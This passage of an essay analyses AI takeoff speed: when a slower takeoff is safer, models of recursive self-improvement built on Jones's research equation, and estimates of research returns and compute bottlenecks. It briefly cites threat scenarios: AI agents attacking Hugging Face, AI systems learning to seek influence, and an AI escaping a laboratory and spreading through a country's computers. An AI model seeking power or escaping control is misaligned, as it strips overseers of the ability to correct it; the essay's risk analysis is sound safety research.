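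For the same reason, a sudden and clearly marked danger might be easier to stop than a gradual one. Before the first nuclear test, physicists investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and before CERN started its particle collider, others examined whether it could destroy the Earth. Each project had a definite starting point, so people could assess the risk beforehand. In a slow takeoff, each model is only a little more capable than the last, so developers may take each step without reconsidering the whole risk.

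But these two cases are weak evidence. The findings of both investigations were reassuring, so nobody knows whether the projects would have stopped if they had been worse. A fast takeoff has a clear threshold only if developers know beforehand which system will start it. Governments can also create thresholds in a slow takeoff. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours making it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards.

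People sometimes respond to warnings. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and biologists at the 1975 Asilomar Conference agreed to limit some potentially dangerous genetic research until they knew more. But OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and the Asilomar agreement involved a fairly small field, so neither shows that people would accept a long and expensive halt.

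### More builders and a longer contest

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect competitors to catch up during a slow takeoff, and some of them could be careless. Each additional developer with dangerous capabilities is another chance for something to go wrong. A careful leader would also have less of an advantage, because a lead of a given number of months amounts to less progress in a slow takeoff. Its systems might not be far enough ahead to contain whatever a careless rival builds. Safety measures also take time and computing power, which a rival can save by skipping them.

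The first safe system might not prevent others from building an unsafe one. An AI that respects human independence and scientific curiosity might let people keep experimenting, even with the AI's own goals. People would then need institutions that could prevent dangerous projects or shut them down quickly, for as long as anyone could start one.

Commercial pressure could increase too, because a slow takeoff gives companies years to sell nearly general systems. If safe design adds 10 percent to costs, a small laboratory run by worried people may accept this more readily than a trillion-dollar company with impatient shareholders. But a slow takeoff also makes small accidents that frighten customers and regulators more likely, and these would give companies a reason to spend more on safety. A fast takeoff would leave little time for either effect.

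Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could help more people make new biological weapons, direct large swarms of drones, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between states until a major war breaks out. More advanced AI might help defend against some of these dangers, so a slower takeoff could leave people exposed to them for longer. It would also delay the benefits. About 62 million people die each year, and Bostrom thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most deaths from ageing and disease. He deliberately considers only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in the risk of extinction.

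However, a fast takeoff is likely to concentrate power. The whole world would rely on the competence and good intentions of whichever team got there first, and others would have little time to intervene. Whether a slower takeoff is safer overall depends on how much damage one bad system can do when others oppose it. If defences hold, failures stay local and people can learn from them, so having many developers is fairly safe. But if a single misaligned system can do irreversible harm anyway, every extra developer adds to the danger.

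The reason a takeoff is slow also matters. Carlsmith worries that international restrictions on AI would tend to centralise its development and concentrate power. If governments slowed takeoff this way, they could remove the balance of power that makes a slow takeoff attractive.

### Control that passes in small steps

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubts that a catastrophe would begin with a powerful, malicious AI surprising its creators. In the first part of the alternative he describes, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which is often different from what they want. He calls the result "a slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, if a government used AI to raise its citizens' self-reported happiness, the figure might rise every year while their lives got worse. Eventually, systems that nobody understood would run most of society, every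 indicator would look good, and giving the systems up would be as drastic as living like the Amish.

Extra time helps little with this kind of fault, because people judge the system by the same measures it is optimising. However long the takeoff lasts, they might never notice that anything needs correcting. In the second part of Christiano's account, AI systems learn to seek influence, which could lead to a rapid change for the worse. Even a slow takeoff could therefore end in a sudden loss of control.

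It isn't obvious how misleading measures would lead to a permanent loss of control. People have lived with bad statistics for a long time, and auditors, journalists and voters have exposed some of them. AI could help people find better measures, and a slower takeoff would give them more time to do it. Time helps more clearly when AI systems seize power separately and visibly. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from a laboratory and spreading through one country's computers, and another doing the same elsewhere. People may have regained control by the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but probably not if it comes within a few days.

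One disadvantage of a slower takeoff is that it gives people time to become dependent on AI systems before they see any danger. But a fast takeoff would not prevent people from handing control to AI, and might make them do it in a hurry.

### Which months are worth most

Bostrom expects moderate progress in safety research before anyone has a general system, when researchers can study only its predecessors. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects this to bring a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for some weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the rate before the system existed, and very slow progress after that. A month of research just after the system arrives would then contribute much more to safety than a month before it exists or a month ten years later.

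In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI sooner and then pause before deploying it widely. In one case where AGI would otherwise be five years away, the best time to deploy it under his model is after only 1.3 years. Bostrom assumed the rates of progress in the model rather than measuring them, so the exact figures mean little. The general pattern is more credible, and it agrees with Amodei's view that today's models are far more informative than those of 2023. Bostrom also warns that people who pause too early may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

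A longer takeoff can therefore leave researchers less time for useful work. Suppose one takeoff lasts four years, but AI is too weak for researchers to learn much from it until the final month, after which it becomes superintelligent. Another lasts only a year, but for six months of it researchers can study systems that behave dangerously and can't yet overpower anyone. In the shorter takeoff, researchers have six times as long with the systems they most need to study.

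Even those months help only if researchers can make progress in them. If making superintelligence safe takes six years, a two-year takeoff and a five-year takeoff are both too short. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay arguing that superintelligence should not be built for a long time, asks whether three years with nearly human-level systems would change that conclusion, but is pessimistic about making the necessary breakthroughs in that time. A year or two of testing and improvement could make a large difference if researchers' methods are basically sound, but if they need an entirely different way of building AI, they might spend that time refining methods that will fail.

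### When slower is safer

A slower takeoff is safer, other things equal, to the extent that these conditions hold:

1. Dangerous faults appear in a recognisable form while AI systems are still too weak to do irreversible harm.
2. Much of the extra time comes while people have such systems to study.
3. Researchers have methods that improve with time, and what they learn still applies to stronger systems.
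4. Somebody acts on the warnings, can make other developers act on them, and keeps a working means of correction.
5. People's ability to contain dangerous systems grows at least as fast as the number of developers who can build them.
6. Whatever slows the takeoff does not create a greater danger, such as an unchecked concentration of power.

If any of the first three fails, the extra time is mostly wasted. A slower takeoff could be more dangerous than a fast one if the fifth or sixth fails, or if the fourth fails and people grow more dependent on AI while ignoring the warnings. The last three depend mainly on companies and governments, and might turn out much the same whichever research path people choose. The first three depend partly on the path, since some architectures may give researchers weak systems that closely resemble the strong ones.

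## What determines how fast an AI system improves once it does its own research?

How long researchers can study a weak system before they face a strong one depends on how quickly the first leads to the second. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed this speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A thousand good engineers supply more optimisation power than ten, and the same team makes more progress on a new design full of obvious flaws than on a mature one.

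Once the system does its own research, each improvement makes the top of the fraction larger. It may also make the bottom larger, because each improvement found leaves one fewer to find. Progress speeds up if the top grows faster than the bottom, but the fraction alone doesn't show whether it will.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces technology. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from its central equation, which Ord gives as

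d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI, a convenient measure is software efficiency, the amount of research work a system does with a given amount of compute.
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for how productive the labour is.
- λ, which is above 0 and at most 1, reflects how much researchers get in one another's way. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate.
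- β, which is above 0, reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

AI researchers have already used up some of the easy ideas and can't make the same gains again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

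Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the proportional rise in *A* per unit of time:

growth rate = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

This equation has the form of Bostrom's fraction, with the labour term as the optimisation power and *A*^β as the recalcitrance. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If β = 0.5, it halves each time *A* quadruples. Steady growth therefore takes an ever larger workforce, and Chan and colleagues note that this has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

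### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then the compute they run on, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by *A* again,

growth rate = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, only the last term changes. It rises with *A* when λ is larger than β and falls when λ is smaller. Progress therefore accelerates only if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but in this model it does so only if *r* is high enough.

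If research effort grows at a steady rate, *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At *r* = 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips supply four times as much AI labour. The next doubling requires twice as much effort as the last, so it takes less time. At *r* = 0.8, the labour grows only 1.74-fold, so the next doubling takes longer. Tadepalli collects published central estimates of *r* for software research, which range from about 0.8 to 4.

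For example, if λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| *r* = λ/β | β | Exponent 1+λ−β | First four doublings, in months | Time to become 1,024 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | 12 years |

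At *r* = 2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 20.5 months. On a graph, *A* climbs towards a vertical asymptote at that point. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual view is that the equation describes part of the climb well but stops being accurate some time before the asymptote. At *r* = 0.8 progress slows down but never stops, and a thousandfold gain in twelve years is still large.

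The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but only partly determines how sharply. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, *r* is again 2, but the first four doublings take 6, 5.0, 4.2 and 3.6 months, and the asymptote comes after about 38 months. Two research paths could therefore have the same *r* and the same first doubling time, yet one could give people nearly twice as much time before the asymptote as the other.

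Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β in the third column of the table. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either one can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. Away from 1 their values can differ, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which definition a writer is using. For example, if λ is 1, an *r* of 1.5 in Ord's sense is an *r* of 2 here.

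In this model *A* is efficiency, so the amount of AI labour grows but the intelligence of each system does not. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks of it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent, and the fastest route would presumably improve both efficiency and intelligence.

### Generation time

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeding up the search for the next. In practice, an AI system does some research, and the developer has to build the results into a new system before they can speed up further research. Ord compares this loop to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound has to cross the room before the microphone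 can pick it up. Steps that short hardly matter, but each round of AI improvement can take months or years.

Call the time that turn number *n* takes its generation time, *T*ₙ, and the gain in *A* from that turn Δ*A*ₙ. If no turn can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of turns fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date, however fast the gains grow. Ord turns this observation into a theorem. *A* reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if

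Σ*T*ₙ converges and Σ Δ*A*ₙ diverges to +∞.

Infinitely many turns have to fit into a finite time, and their combined gains have to exceed any limit. Ord calls the time requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many ever-shorter steps.

A toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both requirements. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

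The turns must also get shorter fast enough to produce a vertical asymptote. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length still grows without limit, though slowly, so there is no asymptote even if every turn makes the system a billion times better. But if turn *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1/*n* are enough. This is because the slope of the graph is the gain in a turn divided by the time it takes. Since the gain is always finite, the slope can become infinite only if the time shrinks to zero.

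If each turn of the loop needs a three-month training run, the loop can turn at most four times a year, and a vertical asymptote is impossible. In the example with *r* = 2, the fourth doubling takes 2.1 months, which is less time than the new system's training run would need.

Progress could still be extremely fast. Four turns multiply *A* by 16 if each turn doubles it, and by 10,000 if each turn makes it ten times larger. The gains may also grow from turn to turn. If *A* starts at 2 and each turn squares it, it reaches 65,536 within a year. A three-month training run therefore guarantees that progress comes in separate steps but doesn't limit their size. A developer with a correction time of six months will have built two more generations before the fix is in use.

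The three-month figure isn't fixed either. Besides making training more efficient, developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, as Chan and colleagues point out. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. Ord notes that some loops are much shorter than others. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, but an agent can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds. However, each very short loop covers only a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own tools without changing the underlying model will probably run out of useful changes soon.

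Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and sketches what might happen instead. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. The growth rate rises only in the next stage, as AI takes over more of the work and turns get shorter. Once turns can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential rate, if each turn still improves *A* by about the same proportion. Eventually *A* approaches some ceiling and levels off.

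This makes an approaching asymptote hard to recognise from the data. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, continuing the pattern would give growth of roughly e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. That is faster than any exponential but has no asymptote, though many people would conclude from the data that it was heading for one. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can never show whether growth will reach an asymptote, because that depends on how generation times and gains behave afterwards. A measured *r* above 1 and a generation time that keeps falling are each some evidence of future acceleration.

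### What else the research needs

The derivation of *r* assumed that research requires only AI labour. It also requires compute for experiments, data, and work that only people can do, and the need for any of these can weaken the loop.

Experiments are probably the easiest factor to add to the equation. Suppose that research effort depends on labour and on the compute for experiments, *E*, in the combination *L*^0.4 × *E*^0.6. If *E* stays fixed, doubling labour produces only 0.4 of a doubling in effort, so *r* falls to 0.4 times its earlier value, for example from 2 to 0.8. With λ = 1, the doublings that took 6, 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months now take 6, 6.4, 6.9 and 7.4, so progress no longer accelerates. If labour cannot replace experiments at all, progress is slower still, because extra AI researchers would just wait for results.

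Better algorithms may also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would let the same chips run more of them as *A* rises. How much this helps depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at full scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it.

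Accounting for tasks that resist automation requires a larger change to the model. Tadepalli objects that in Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead splits research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which it cannot do at all.

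The tasks that only people can do limit how fast research can go. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work, and every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Once AI does the other nine tenths almost instantly, every human researcher can move to the remaining tenth, and research goes at most ten times as fast as it did without AI. The limit is higher if more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Tadepalli measures this with σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed and approaches 1 as substitution gets easier. At σ = 0.5, research could go up to a hundred times as fast with people still doing that tenth.

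For progress to go on accelerating, the share of tasks that only people can do has to keep shrinking. Tadepalli derives two conditions, and both have to hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

Here η is the percentage by which AI's output per unit of compute on automated tasks rises when *A* rises by 1 percent. If *A* is efficiency, η is 1 and the first condition is again *r* > 1. The symbol μ is the percentage by which the human-only share falls when *A* rises by 1 percent. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, μ has to be above 0.25, so each doubling of *A* has to automate more than about 16 percent of the tasks still left to people. If σ is 0, that threshold rises to about 29 percent.

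Neither condition can make up for the other. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, people become the bottleneck. If it learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the developer has to spread the same compute over more tasks, and the amount of AI labour never grows. Tadepalli compares greater efficiency to population growth among the automated researchers. In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so research can accelerate indefinitely without being fully automated.

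*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. A shortage of data weakens the link from algorithms to capability, because even an excellent training method needs data. In Tadepalli's notation, η falls below 1. If it falls to 0.5, an *r* of 2 drops to 1 and progress no longer accelerates.

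AI research may be less affected by this than other fields. As Chan and colleagues explain, an AI agent can change a training method, observe the result and learn from it, so it generates data as it works. In biology, feedback is often slower, noisier and more expensive.

Limited training compute can also reduce the gain from better algorithms, because some algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once the algorithms are good enough for the available compute, improving them adds nothing until developers build more data centres. The paper cites evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large models. But developers were making their models larger throughout that period, so they may have looked for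 algorithms that suited large models. They might have found others if compute had stopped growing.

Finally, software efficiency has a limit, which Jones's equation leaves out. In the equation, ideas get harder to find but never run out, so *A* can grow indefinitely. But if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its speed. A limit on one part can also limit the whole. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to zero, the total only halves. As a system approaches such limits, β in effect rises and *r* falls.

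These ceilings may be well below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several that could come first, including the limits of neural networks, of silicon chips, and of the information in the training data. A very fast takeoff could end at a fairly modest level of capability, which would leave people in a much better position than its speed alone suggests.

### A speed-up that lasts and one that fades

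Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress whose growth rate rises with *A* while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay the same. A one-off speed-up raises the growth rate once. If a company suddenly has ten times as many equally good researchers, and λ is 1, its software improves ten times as fast. But the exponent on *A* has not changed, so later growth still depends on *r*.

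Over the first few years, a project whose progress is not self-sustaining can improve faster than one whose progress is. Suppose two projects both have λ = 1. The first has an *r* of 0.8, so its progress cannot sustain itself, but automation gives it a tenfold speed-up at the start. Its first doubling takes 0.6 months instead of six. The doublings then lengthen, and they are back to six months when the software is 10,000 times as efficient, a little under two and a half years after the start. The second project has an *r* of 1.2 and no initial speed-up. Its progress accelerates throughout, but it takes about three years and seven months to become 10,000 times as efficient. By then its doublings take only 1.3 months and it will soon overtake the first, but people would have had less time to correct faults in the first project.

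Ord similarly points out that a constant progress multiplier of 10 would leave the shape of the curve unchanged but still bring many of the dangers. A research path with an *r* safely below 1 can therefore still be fast, because its speed also depends on the size of the first jump, which *r* does not measure.

Acceleration can also sustain itself for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of model development than others, probably those where it can easily check its results, such as making a finished model run faster. Progress on those parts could speed up further progress, causing a "growth spurt" that lasts until they can't be improved further or the neglected parts become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues' definition counts a spurt as self-sustaining acceleration for as long as it lasts. Tadepalli reserves the term "software intelligence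 explosion" for acceleration that continues however high *A* gets. Two researchers looking at the same year of rapid progress could therefore disagree about whether an explosion had begun simply because they define it differently.

An acceleration might also be confined to a few abilities, because the loop only requires AI systems to be good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think this ability, perhaps along with mathematics and programming, could improve quickly while progress on messier work remains slow. That would not be a full takeoff unless the narrow system discovered something more widely useful, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Such a discovery is quite possible, so a narrow acceleration would be only partly reassuring.

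### Why chips and money take longer

All these calculations hold compute fixed. Over a longer period AI could increase *C* as well, by designing better chips or by earning the money to buy more of them.

This feedback is slower because more has to happen in each round. A developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, but to use a better chip design, a manufacturer has to adapt its factory, produce the chips and ship them to a data centre that someone else has had to build and connect to a power supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that these manufacturing and construction cycles take years. AI may shorten some of the steps, but concrete still needs time to set, and local opposition can block construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

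The economic loop is longer still. A more capable system has to attract customers, the customers have to change how they work, and the resulting income has to pay for compute or data before capability rises again. A single company can go through this loop faster than a whole economy, and Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at the company level. Investors who expect future income can shorten the loop further by paying for chips in advance, but their money does not speed up factory construction much.

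Feedback can still speed up software progress when *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.8 and compute stays fixed, software progress gradually slows. If compute instead doubles every two years, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at *r*/(1−*r*) times that of compute, or four times in this case. Efficiency then doubles every six months for as long as compute keeps growing at that rate.

Even with *r* below 1, progress would accelerate if better software led to enough new compute. At an *r* of 0.8, with λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency would have to increase compute by about 19 percent. That is a fairly small increase, but the developer might wait years for it, so the acceleration would be gradual. This is close to what Cotra calls a slow takeoff. If *r* is above 1, software progress can accelerate without new factories and chips.

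## How fast would a takeoff from large language models be?

Companies spend far more on large language models than on any other research path, and this path also has the best data on research effort and results. Economists can estimate *r* by comparing the research effort put into these models with the gains in software efficiency. So far, their estimates fall on both sides of 1.

### How much progress could fit into one year

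Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens inside an AI company after it automates all its research. They assume the company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They also assume that compute stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check it. Software has a ceiling in their model, and *r* falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the ceiling.

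Nobody knows the inputs precisely, so Davidson and Houlden drew each one at random from a range and ran the simulation many times.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* just after full automation, with compute for experiments fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
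| Doublings in the pace of progress for each doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18 percent at least ten years did. For a four-month window, the figures were 41 and 12 percent. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress in one year would require a major paradigm change.

A "year of progress" here means a year of overall progress at recent rates, half of which they attribute to software and half to growing compute. Software alone would therefore have to advance by six years' worth to produce three years of overall progress. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and three more to reach OpenAI's o3. If AI progress ran at three times its earlier pace and correcting a fault took six months, AI would advance by a year and a half's worth at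 the earlier pace before the fix was in use.

The one-year results depend more on the assumed initial speed-up than on the feedback loop. Suppose software progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there. Fitting three years of overall progress into one would then require at least a sixfold jump, and fitting in ten years would require at least a twentyfold jump. Davidson and Houlden spread the possible speed-ups evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives these jumps probabilities of 60 and 17 percent. The simulation's own figures are almost exactly the same, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The feedback makes a difference over four months, where a constant speed would give a probability of only 21 percent for three years of progress and zero for ten. With the middle values, *r* drops below 1 after software has covered just a sixth of the distance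 to the ceiling.

The eightfold speed-up is Davidson and Houlden's judgment. Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that correspond to a roughly tenfold software speed-up. When they estimated the separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold one. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

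The distance to the ceiling is even harder to estimate, and they did so by comparing AI with the human brain. They guess that training the first system able to do all AI research will take about 10^28 computing operations, against roughly 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning, so AI training could become about ten thousand times as efficient by matching human learning. They add further gains because the brain sees little data for its size, spends only a fraction of its time on relevant material, and is the product of blind evolution. The total is between 6 and 16 factors of ten. The largest historical gain in training efficiency they found was two factors of ten, over three years.

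Davidson and Houlden say that guesswork influences their results and that they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The simulation is useful for showing which guesses matter. Someone who expects a much faster takeoff has to argue for a larger initial jump, or for a high *r* together with a distant ceiling.

### Why the estimates of *r* straddle 1

Davidson and Houlden reached their middle value of 1.2 for *r* by adjusting an estimate from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raised this to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and then to 4 for improvements after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be inventing new methods for ever larger computers. Finally, they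 lowered it to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are large enough to move the result across the threshold. Without the doubling for capability, the result would be about 0.6, and without the correction for larger computers, it would be about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump is the share of their chosen range that lies above 1.

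Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Chan and colleagues put the central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but the ranges are wide and, taken together, run from below 1 to above it.

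One reason is that ideas move between fields. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a type of connection between layers that came from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort that produced it. Papers also leave out most of the work companies do to train models. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that the rate was constant.

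Another estimate measures research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute. Each year since late 2022, software efficiency has roughly tripled, while OpenAI's compute has grown about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, as it does of spending, *r* is about 0.96. This estimate leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

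All these estimates come from a period when compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, only labour, which makes up a third of research effort, could still grow, and every estimate would have to be divided by three. Ho and Whitfill's central values would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the level needed for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden correct for the same thing but cut *r* by only a quarter. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the largest training runs, which grew along with compute, so companies could never run more of these experiments. If so, growing compute contributed less to past progress than it seems to have, and stopping its growth would slow progress less.

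Tadepalli estimates separately how fast AI gets more efficient at tasks it can already do and how fast it learns new ones, since an explosion needs both. For new tasks, Tadepalli uses measurements of how long the tasks that a model can complete with 50 percent success take skilled humans. That length has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated returns are 3.45 for new tasks (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both are high enough for an explosion in 49 percent of the simulations. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could only lower that figure.

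In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate at which algorithms become more efficient accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude.

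Ho and Whitfill think analysts have learned most of what they can from the existing data and that they would learn more from experiments. A company could randomly assign different compute budgets to its research teams and compare what they discover. Researchers could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They could also vary the data and the algorithm separately, to find out how much of past "software" progress actually came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives. A company could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But testing a method at full scale takes as much compute as a full training run, which few organisations have.

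### Whether compute would hold the research back

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well compute and researchers can substitute for each other. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, adding enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage would eventually hold research back however many researchers there were.

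Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate is 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. They then tried assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than just compute. Those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive even as compute got cheaper. On this assumption the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers cannot replace experiments at all. Software progress could then accelerate without more compute only if it would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, a condition they find fairly implausible.

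We can't tell from the data which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An error in the fraction would not affect the estimates if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The estimate of −0.10 is especially doubtful, because a constant fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never grew. If that were true and researchers could not replace experiments at all, a decade of hiring would have added nothing to these companies' research, which is hard to believe.

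Small experiments help less than one might expect, because even a test that needs only a model a thousandth the size of the largest has to grow as the largest models grow. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, between the two estimates, so their results depend on this question too.

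### How strong the loop is now

The estimates so far mostly describe a company that has already automated its research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback loop, with people still in it, is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
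2. How much research effort grows when models become more capable. Nobody has measured this well.
3. How much more capable models become when algorithms improve. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' benchmark results on one scale, algorithms that are 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 points.

The product exceeds 1 if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. A point is a small step, roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

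The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period did not show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

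The 9 percent is probably too high. It rests on engineers' self-reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one input to research, so even a real fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research effort less than fourfold. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

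The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 percent. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. At that rate, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. At the lowest rate they list, 1.5 times, the threshold would rise to about 42 percent. The rate of efficiency gains is also the largest source of doubt about Tadepalli's result.

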